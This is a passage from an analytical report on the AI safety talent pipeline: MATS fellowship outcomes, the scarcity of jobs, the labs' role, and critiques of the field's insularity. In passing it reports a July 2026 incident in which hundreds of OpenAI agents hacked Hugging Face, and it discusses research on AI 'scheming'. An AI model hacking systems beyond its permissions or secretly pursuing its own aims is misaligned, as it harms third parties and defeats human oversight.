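share in alignment work = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × *q*

| Silent alumni in alignment work | All alumni in alignment work |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| A quarter | 49% |
| Half | 63% |
| 78%, as among those who replied | 78% |
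| All | 90% |

The two extremes are very unlikely, but response bias probably means that the true figure was below 78%.

MATS could narrow this range by looking up all its alumni, as BlueDot did for its 2022 course. In the discussion under its 2024 results, MATS said it was doing this and would publish the findings separately.

Some respondents thought the programme had harmed them. One said it had made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they didn't put all the blame on MATS. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without it, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. A former machine-learning engineer thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in that job.

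### After the 2024 extension

About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS followed up with the fellows, and 18 of the 36 took part. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and four were doing some safety-related work. The other three had no job, grant or place on a course.

Because 18 people didn't reply, the share working full-time on AI safety could have been anywhere from 31%, if none of them were, to 81%, if all of them were. MATS had chosen everyone in this group twice, first for the programme and then for the extension.

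Few fellows had got the kind of position they had planned on. About a third were doing independent research, which many had described as unstable, and MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had aimed for a frontier lab and got the role they wanted at one. It called the three fellows' unemployment a partial failure of its preparation for life after the programme. It planned to offer more careers coaching and to identify people at risk earlier, such as those with visa problems or no backup plan.

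### The 2025 survey and newer figures

The survey in the third quarter of 2025 reached more recent cohorts. MATS received 123 replies but gives no response rate. It had supported over 500 researchers by January 2026, so probably about a quarter of alumni answered. At that rate, nonresponse could skew the results even more. If 80% of those who replied were in the field, the share of all alumni in the field could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

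The survey is more useful on what alumni thought they had gained from MATS.

| Benefit | People naming it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the accompanying text, connections and résumés mattered most and people named skills less often, but skills come first in the table. In 2024, too, more alumni said MATS had improved their skills (49%) than said it had given them something to show employers (38%). Still, people named résumés, connections and references 75 times in total, although the same person may have named more than one. Quite a lot of the programme's value seems to come from showing employers which newcomers are good, which can save employers time even when it adds no researcher to the field.

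Publication records don't depend on people answering a survey. MATS keeps a list of what its alumni publish, and *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts how many of the fellows on it have at least one publication. Separating those whose last cohort was an extension from the others gives this picture:

| Cohort | Published, without the extension | Published, with the extension |
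|---|---|---|
| Fifth (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sixth (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Seventh (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Eighth (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, people who did the extension were more likely to have published. The extension gave them extra months to finish their papers, which fellows said they needed. But MATS gave extensions to people whose mentors and reviewers already thought highly of their work, and the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the extra time and how much from this selection. The eighth cohort's figures may be lower only because it had less time to publish.

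According to MATS's latest figure, on its website in late 2026, 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January it had said that approximately 80% worked in AI safety or security. MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at either figure, how many people it traced or what counts as working in the field. If the newer figure covers all alumni, it is better evidence than any of the surveys and suggests that most fellows stay in the field, though they may well have been heading there already.

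### What fellows would have done otherwise

In summer 2023, MATS asked fellows what they would have done if the programme had not existed, and allowed more than one answer. 50% said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied by themselves and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Thirteen of the 60 said they would probably have done research with a mentor anyway, and ten of those were students.

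Fellows' written answers about what they would have done without MATS vary a lot. One would have been finishing a doctorate in pure mathematics, and another helping with research to make AI more capable. MATS probably changed what those two did that summer. A third would have worked with the same mentor, but remotely and, they thought, much less productively.

Seventeen fellows also compared MATS with what they would probably have done otherwise. Nine said they would have spent the summer somewhat less usefully, and eight said much less usefully. The question was optional, and people who have just enjoyed a free summer of research are unlikely to tell the organisers that it wasn't useful.

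In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni who had published said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Some alumni thought MATS had only sped things up, 14% by one to six months and 10% by more than six months.

Thirty per cent of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. People who are willing and able to work unpaid for a summer can also afford to study or do research without a programme, so many of them might have found another way into the field. But they answered after they knew how the programme had turned out, and may have forgotten how risky it looked beforehand.

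Kidd thinks that independent work is usually a poor substitute for MATS. When the programme accepted about 15% of applicants, he wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find a better option. Some had already done AI safety research. If he is right, MATS gives able people something they can't easily get elsewhere, but it has also turned away people of similar ability. Comparing their later careers with those of fellows would show how much difference a place makes.

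MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have helped found an AI safety organisation or research team. One respondent in 2024 wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If even a few of these groups would not have started without the programme, it could have been very valuable, although most fellows would have entered the field anyway.

### Comparing the last admitted with the waitlisted

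The 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist are the natural comparison group for those who received offers. At least one mentor had ranked each of them, so they had passed the same marking, tests and interviews, but they came slightly lower on the mentors' lists.

Someone would first have to define success, for example as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. For each mentor, they would take the last few applicants who got offers and the first few who didn't. They could then check public profiles to see what each person was doing, ideally without knowing who had got an offer.

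If 80% of the last people admitted and 60% of the waitlisted later worked in the field, a place at MATS would have raised the chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points. Five places would produce one additional researcher. The share of fellows working in the field who wouldn't have entered it without MATS, *s*, would be (80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 0.25.

One cohort is too small for a precise answer. With 63 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 16 points either way. Combining four cohorts of the same size would halve that margin. MATS has several years of application data, so it wouldn't need to wait for this summer's applicants to find jobs. It would need to handle those records carefully, because people supplied them for another purpose.

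Many waitlisted people will join another fellowship or get into MATS later. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts candidates who have tried several times. The comparison would have to keep everyone in the group they were assigned to by the first decision, or the waitlist group would lose its most determined members. It would then measure the effect of getting an offer the first time.

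A comparison at the scoring stage would include more people but be much less informative. MATS let through many applicants with middling scores, and mentors ranked only 8% of applicants in the second-highest fifth by score. Most people just above any cutoff would therefore also have missed MATS, so the difference in outcomes between the groups would be tiny even if the programme had a large effect.

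The waitlist comparison is also weak evidence about the very best fellows, because nobody on the waitlist is a good match for someone whom every mentor wanted. Rocket and colleagues expected most of the programme's impact to come from a few exceptional people. Those fellows may achieve the most, but they were also the most likely to succeed without MATS. For a funder deciding whether to pay for another 60 places, though, the outcomes of people near the selection cutoff are more relevant.

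A lottery would be more reliable, because chance alone would decide who got in. MATS would have trouble running one for all its places, since mentors choose their own fellows and might not agree to work with someone picked at random. It could instead draw lots only when a mentor considers two candidates equally good, so that no mentor would have to take the weaker candidate.

Nobody has published a study comparing MATS fellows with waitlisted applicants, or one based on an admissions lottery, and the same appears to be true of every similar AI safety programme. Coefficient Giving has assessed MATS but kept its assessments private, so there may be better evidence that isn't public.

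## Jobs at the end of the route, and the objection that it feeds the AI companies

Once a fellowship and any extension end, the fellow needs an employer or another grant.

### Applicants, places and posts

Even the fellowships are hard to get. Larkin gives acceptance rates of roughly 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records that one unsuccessful applicant to MATS spent 4 hours on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test. If the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 spent half as long on average, they put in about 24,000 hours, or some 13 years of full-time work, for 126 offers. Applicants can reuse some of that work, because other fellowships ask similar questions.

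There are now so many fellowships that many people finish one. A spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, with perhaps several hundred more in governance. The estimate includes people who do two or three programmes in a row.

There are far fewer jobs. The most detailed public count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, dates from that September. Its author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then went through their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had. This gave about 620 people in technical safety work and 489 in governance, advocacy and similar work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. Some of the technical employers were:

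| Employer | Kind | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | 50 |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | 40 |
| METR | Nonprofit that tests AI models | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | 30 |
| Goodfire | Company that studies models' inner workings | 29 |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University centre | 10 |

The count has errors in both directions. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A Cambridge research centre is listed with 25 people, but an employee there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without using the label. The researcher expected the count to be too low overall, which seems likely. BlueDot's chief executive has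 since given a much higher estimate of two to three thousand people, but without a list that anyone could check.

The three frontier labs in the table and Meta have 90 of the 620 technical staff, or about 15%. This figure is probably low too, because the count lists all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, while Anthropic (2026) names separate teams for alignment training, alignment science and stress-testing in a recruiting notice.

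Technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, which would mean some 130 extra posts in the year after the count. Applying that rate to BlueDot's figure gives 420 to 630 extra posts a year in all kinds of safety work. Employers also replace people who leave, and some fellows go back to a degree or start something of their own. Still, the fellowships seem to produce at least three people for every job the field adds.

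That is hard to reconcile with MATS's figures, which show 75–80% of its earlier alumni working in the field, unless graduates of other fellowships do much worse or many people are counted as being in the field while they are still training. Both explanations are plausible. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, an advertisement for another fellowship, says that about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Fellows on these extensions are doing safety research but will need a job afterwards.

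### What the fellowships train people to do

Pranjal Garg had been applying for short-term research jobs for a few years, and in the last few months specifically for ones in AI safety, mostly without success. Applying involved reading many project descriptions. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published in December, treats each project as a bet by senior researchers on what the next generation should learn. Garg collected the projects and mentors that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labelled them by research theme.

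Garg's findings begin with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the numbers inside a model to work out how it arrives at its answers. MATS reported that interpretability made up 44% of its fellows' research in winter 2023–24, compared with 18% for evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous abilities and 17% for ways to oversee and control models. It planned to cut interpretability to 35% the next summer and raise oversight and control to 27%, so interpretability would still be the largest theme.

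A list of projects that gives every mentor equal weight would understate how many newcomers learn Neel Nanda's kind of research. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, supervised ten MATS fellows in one winter, while many mentors take one or two.

The field's staff are spread similarly. In the 2025 count, organisations listed under interpretability employ about 120 people, a fifth of the technical total, including all 40 people counted at Anthropic. The active organisations listed under agent foundations, the subject for which MIRI wrote its reading list, employ eight.

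So a newcomer today mostly learns to run experiments on existing language models. Employers want that skill and it carries over between topics, but a particular research programme can go out of date. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that over the past year it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks practical problems and measures progress by experiment. A fellow who had spent a year on the older approach would have kept the programming skills but lost part of the reason for the project.

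Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research goes further and thinks mechanistic interpretability has probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something more useful. He wrote this in May 2026 in a comment under *Dan Braun's Shortform*, where Braun had complained of nearly the opposite problem, that jobs and grants reward researchers for choosing modest questions. Shlegeris runs an organisation with a competing approach, and nobody can test what would have happened if those researchers had spent the last five years on other work. But if he is even partly right, the fellowships made the mistake larger, because each cohort learned from the existing mentors.

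*Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd's account of a grant he made personally to a fellowship that draws on other disciplines, concedes part of this. It describes "Connectors", researchers who link theory with experiment and sometimes start a new line of work. They take years to develop and few employers advertise for them, but those who succeed often build teams or organisations. The post says MATS was a poor place to train Connectors because it lasted ten weeks, when they would ideally have one to two years, and because it chose fellows to suit established mentors.

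MATS has since opened a residency that comes closer. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months of largely independent research and takes up to 30 people a year.

### What is scarce

Whether the field should train more beginners depends on what is holding it back. A rough model is

posts filled = the smallest of (good candidates, juniors whom senior staff can supervise, posts that funders will pay for)

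In a hypothetical year with 600 good candidates, money for 400 posts, and enough senior staff to supervise 200 new people, employers would fill 200 posts. Training another 600 candidates or doubling the money wouldn't change that number. Hiring 20 more senior researchers who can each supervise five people would raise it to 300.

Most of the recent evidence suggests that a shortage of supervisors limits hiring. Hiring managers told an interviewer from MATS that they had too few experienced researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who could contribute with very little help. This explains how an organisation can reject hundreds of applicants and still say it can't find anyone to hire. However, employers would also give this reason if they simply preferred experienced staff, as most employers do.

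A commenter under *tilmanr's shortform* argued that the field lacks money for paid positions, so people who finish a programme and find no job lose their skills or drop out, wasting their training. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says instead in its advertisement *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) that more money is available for ambitious projects than ever before, but too few organisations exist to do the work. It is offering would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding. Both claims can be true, because a funder with plenty of money still has to find a team it trusts. Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion to AI projects in 2026, so a general shortage of money seems unlikely at present.

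In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), who helps run the crowdfunding site Manifund, points out that much of the field's money comes from lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and suspects that other large donors also depend heavily on AI investments. Chen asked colleagues how likely frontier labs were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would be higher. Such a crash might cut the number of safety jobs just as laid-off engineers started applying for them.

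The shortages also differ by job. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that the entry programmes concentrate on research while other careers are more neglected. Organisations struggle to find people to run their operations. These vacancies can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable, because the job requires both management experience and a good knowledge of the field. Few programmes teach information security, although nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies in one analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board required it.

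There are two good arguments for training more beginners even when supervisors are scarce. Employers get a better choice of candidates, and some of this year's juniors will be able to supervise others in three or four years. The second argument is weaker if AI will be doing most of the research by then.

### What AI is doing to junior posts

Junior researchers have usually contributed by writing code and running experiments that someone senior had chosen. AI agents now do much of this work, and they have begun to choose experiments too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so the test mainly measures judgement about what to try.

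Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. If that trend held throughout, the best model in December 2025 needed around four times as much computing power as the best human attempts.

People in the field mostly infer that employers will want fewer junior people and more senior ones. Anthropic is acting on something like this view. Its residency, which took applications until 22 November 2026, offers professors, technical founders and senior engineers placements of six weeks to six months, paid at the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Residents don't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic says that as models improve, it matters more that researchers can set a direction and choose worthwhile problems.

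*TasteVal* is a mixed result for that argument. The experts and the model were given eight tasks and only had to decide how to investigate them. The test doesn't show that models can decide which problems matter for safety, which is a different skill. But choosing good experiments is a large part of research judgement, and a year earlier many people would have expected senior researchers to remain better at it than models.

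A junior researcher with good AI agents can also do more. Someone who once needed a supervisor's help to get an experiment working may now finish three in a week and bring the supervisor only the results worth discussing. If the field lacks supervision, that would make beginners easier to employ. It is unclear whether this has happened, because the evidence on junior hiring comes from interviews and job advertisements, and nobody seems to have compared junior and senior vacancies over time.

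For someone deciding now whether to start, timing matters more than the average. In the same thread as the comment about funding, a participant describes automated safety research as Anthropic's plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, and expects it increasingly soon. If that is right, a person who needs a year of study, a year of small projects and a fellowship would be looking for a first job in 2029, competing mainly with AI systems.

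### The objection that the route feeds the AI companies

Frontier labs are popular employers among the people the route trains. When MATS asked fellows in early 2024 which organisations they wanted at its career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. Larkin notes that a MATS placement often leads to a job at a lab. The labs have also started recruiting earlier, through their own fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how much experience they require and puts programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI in its most competitive group, alongside MATS.

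Critics say this route helps companies that are racing to build systems nobody can control. A trained person might move into work that makes models more capable. Even one who stays on a safety team may help the company release a product sooner, or make it look responsible to the public and to future recruits.

The figure people usually cite for how many alumni work on AI capabilities comes from MATS's 2024 alumni report, which puts it at 1.4% of respondents, or one person out of 72. The report lists three such people, but two of them answered after MATS had calculated its statistics. One of the three described their work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model), one as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and one as helping start-ups that aim to make AI safer. An earlier version listed five people, but two of them hadn't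 finished the programme in the period the report covered.

Adding the two late replies gives 3 of 74, or about 4%. More than half of the alumni never answered, and someone who had moved to a capabilities team may have been especially reluctant to tell a safety programme. On the other hand, the third person barely fits the category. The share of alumni who went directly from MATS into capabilities work was probably small in 2024, though the report's data are also consistent with a share several times larger.

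Most of the argument is about people whom MATS counts as successes. A former fellow who works on Anthropic's alignment team is among the 49% of respondents with a job or internship in alignment or control. A critic who thinks the labs' safety teams make the AI race worse would count that person as part of the harm. A better survey wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about where the person works.

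### The call to leave

Yoshua Bengio did some of the research that modern AI depends on, and has worked on its risks since ChatGPT appeared. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company has to win because its rivals would be worse, and didn't expect governments to step in quickly enough.

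Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, especially that employees have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but that it lacked time and people. LawZero's need for staff gives him an interest in resignations, but it also answers a common complaint that calls to resign don't offer another job.

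Others had already left, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at the company publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon said that colleagues had mostly accepted the race as a fact and were trying to make their own work as safe as they could.

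Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, whatever its staff want. He describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building and feel trapped, believing that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop but that they may take part in something terrible if they carry on. Benton was going to METR, which assesses the companies' systems from outside. A safety researcher who leaves a lab can stay in the field and take an insider's knowledge to the people checking the company's work.

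### The replies

Nanda defended the labs' safety teams in the 2024 discussion of MATS's results, though he admitted that he was biased as a DeepMind employee. He argued that it is extremely important for whoever builds human-level AI to have a world-class alignment team. He added that some alignment work requires direct access to the strongest models, and that the labs are good places for newcomers to learn, especially engineering. He agreed that it would be bad if fellows were joining capabilities teams.

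The argument from access is right about some work, since nobody can study how a company's training methods affect an unreleased model without the company's help. But outsiders can get some access. METR, an outside organisation, investigated the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's fellows produced Petri, a tool for testing models that anyone can use because the company made it open source. Outsiders still depend on the companies' permission, and Benton says that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. That risk is as much a reason for a law that gives outsiders access as it is for having people inside the companies.

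There is less evidence that safety staff influence their employers. Some of them can criticise their company in public and keep their jobs, which is a good sign. Examples of decisions the company changed as a result would be better evidence, but neither Coxon's account nor Benton's gives much reason to expect many. Both describe people who share the critics' fears and don't think they can stop the race from their positions.

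MATS has also faced the broader worry that training programmes grow the field too fast, produce more people than there are jobs, and push some of them into capabilities work. In 2023 Ryan Kidd replied that most fellows were already graduate students in technical subjects and would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS advertised mainly to people worried about AI risk and paid less than a company internship, which discouraged those who only wanted a career in AI. Alumni had also started organisations that were hiring other people.

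If Kidd is right that fellows were heading into AI in any case, MATS can't have added many people to the industry. Its benefit then comes from steering them towards safety, and lasts only as long as they keep working on it. MATS has asked mentors how committed fellows are to reducing AI risk, and in winter 2023–24 the median rating was 8 out of 10. A critic objected that many of those mentors had chosen to work at labs. MATS answered that lab mentors didn't seem too generous, since their ratings averaged 7.3, against 8.0 from the others. The lower ratings could equally mean that lab mentors had less committed fellows. Ratings made during a fellowship are also weak evidence of what someone will do after five years at a company with valuable shares.

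### What would settle it

How much a fellow adds at a lab depends largely on who would take the job instead. Suppose a safety post is worth 10 units a year with a MATS fellow in it and 9 with the next applicant. The programme adds one unit by placing the fellow there, and about one would be lost if the fellow resigned. If the post would be worth only 2 with the next applicant, both numbers rise to eight. So if lab staff should stay because their replacements would be much worse, that is also a good argument for sending fellows to labs. Neither choice is likely to matter much if the labs can easily replace them. A commenter who works in AI policy told MATS in 2024 that the labs can do so because they are popular and pay well, and that a good researcher therefore adds more at a government institute that has trouble hiring.

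The labs know how close their second-choice candidates were to the people they hired, and could publish this without naming anyone. They could also publish cases in which a safety team asked for a delay or a change, and what happened next. If the teams often got what they asked for, even when it cost the company money, that would strongly support the people who stay. If they got it only when the request cost the company little, Bengio would have the stronger argument.

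The training programmes could use public information to look up everyone who took a first safety job at a lab, say, three years ago. They could then count how many are still in safety, how many have moved to capabilities and how many have left for outside organisations, as Benton did. MATS already follows what its alumni publish, so it has most of the names it would need.

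## Closed networks, shared assumptions and harm to participants

The people who recruit newcomers, train them, pay for the training and later hire them often know one another. These connections help someone who gets an introduction at the right moment, as Nadeau and Kaufman did. Critics say they also narrow the field's thinking, leave people dependent on one funder and have contributed to serious harm to some participants.

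### How the community judges its own work

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, kept meeting members of this community while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She and her colleagues decided to study it in 2022, when the founder of FTX began giving it large sums. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they call it an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other.

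The argument begins with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and joins a company that builds language models. The student then spends evenings reading forum papers about making those models safer. Several of the real histories Bergal collected closely resemble this one. At each step, the people available to judge the student's ideas entered the field by the same route.

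To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the moderators say that having a job in alignment isn't enough. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

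Forecasts affect this too. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, points out that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write. Marius Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Prizes have a more direct effect because the funder also picks the question and the judges.

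Recruiting through personal ties saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger, whereas someone he already knows is "just so much easier". Many Bay Area safety researchers have close friends or partners in the same offices.

There is some evidence that this has hurt the research. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established literature and reinvent its methods. Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago. Scientists in those studies hoped to find language in apes and read too much into what the animals did. The researchers warned that work on scheming comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect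 dangerous AI and may over-interpret what models do in the same way. These critics still take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it.

One remedy is ordinary peer review. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review as a good way to find the truth together, and that a young community is unlikely to have found a better one in comment sections and upvotes. That is a reasonable starting assumption, though peer review in computer science is working poorly at the moment. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have chatbots do the reviewing.

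Peer review also doesn't check whether a result holds up when someone else repeats the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show that alignment papers do worse.

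Ahmed and colleagues' description of how the community works is convincing, but most specialised fields have similar habits; academics also review their friends' papers and marry their colleagues. To show that AI safety is unusually closed, researchers would need to compare it with other fields.

### Gebru and Torres on the movement's roots

Ahmed's paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of First Monday. The same issue carried the best-known attack on the movement's origins, by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru and Torres coined the word TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are beliefs about improving on the human species, spreading into space or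 building machines cleverer than people.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that the wish for profit explains why Google and Microsoft pay for AI, but not why anybody founded companies to build human-level AI. In Torres's account, the founders of DeepMind got that goal from the TESCREAL movement, and effective altruism and transhumanism heavily influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky, now one of the most vocal opponents of building such systems, helped DeepMind get started.

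The second part of the argument is that the thinking behind the goal of building human-level AI comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres say that racism, sexism and similar attitudes persist in the movement pursuing this goal, and that talk of "safety" helps its members avoid accountability. Torres adds that the movement uses "existential catastrophe" to include any failure to reach its preferred future, and that it counts posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so by its definitions *Homo sapiens* could disappear without human extinction.

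In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, agrees that people who quarrel about AI in Silicon Valley often share assumptions they don't notice. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, but both expect AI to determine much of the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

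Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes AI might kill everybody within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, whether or not they care about people in the distant future. That seems right about the case for AI safety research, which anyone can make by pointing to the risk to people alive today. It is a weaker answer to the historical claim, because recruitment by this community may well have helped start the companies it now warns about.

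The eugenics argument provides little evidence about today's trainees. An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, and Torres accepts that many people at the AI companies reject the ideologies or have never heard of them. It would take a survey to find out whether people who come through BlueDot or MATS hold discriminatory views, and the argument isn't based on one.

The community does look narrow in other ways. In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, and most were young and male. They were not complacent about their field, though, as few thought that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived.

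The critics had a small network of their own. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's two editors, collected papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and says the contributors helped review one another's work. The editors attribute this to computing venues' resistance to papers about power. Safety researchers give a similar reason for preferring their own forums to journals.

### How far apart safety and ethics are

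Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions that nobody can appeal. Their work overlaps with AI safety, so one test of the safety field's narrowness is how often the two groups work together.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers and authors by keyword, then examined co-authorship. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

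Those percentages imply that for every collaboration across the divide there were about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, which gives

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field, so the specialists do favor co-authors from their own.

But the numbers fit together exactly if you leave out everyone who had done both kinds of work, and Roytburg and Miller count those people as 51% of authors with at least two papers. The keyword method probably overstates the size of this group, because a single stray term can make an author "mixed". Even so, the 83% figure applies to specialists, and a large share of regular authors aren't specialists.

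Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in this network write a great many papers. A better sign of separation is the real, though not enormous, gap between the 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs that were within five steps of each other and the 21.5% under random labels.

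AI ethics and AI safety research overlap more in their subjects than in their researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and present harm, and safety papers with risks from what future systems might be able to do. Both covered concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the hostility between the two groups confuses and deters newcomers, who encounter animosity instead of a clear disagreement.

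For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. Their results suggest differences in training. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others and valued research on human subjects less. Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so the survey was less likely to reach people who never mix with the other field.

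None of these studies covers the forum posts that this route has traditionally produced. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts. An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), left out both blog posts and preprints, though it described LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central places for discussing AI safety. When MATS surveyed its early alumni, LessWrong posts were the most common form of publication. A count that included the forums might well show a wider divide.

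### Has the field widened?

Defenders of the field reply that this picture is out of date, because safety researchers now publish at the same conferences as everyone else. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences. They found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Safety papers overtook ethics papers in number in 2025, and 97% of the safety papers from the whole period appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language conferences.

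The number of authors has also grown well beyond the old network. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had written only on the safety side, compared with about 620 full-time technical staff in the 2025 count of safety organisations. Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition of safety, and most of those authors have a single paper, but 1,233 have at least two, about twice the number of staff. Many of the people now publishing on AI safety have probably never attended a rationalist workshop.

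The range of subjects and methods is another matter. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. The study also recorded what kinds of evidence the papers used:

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
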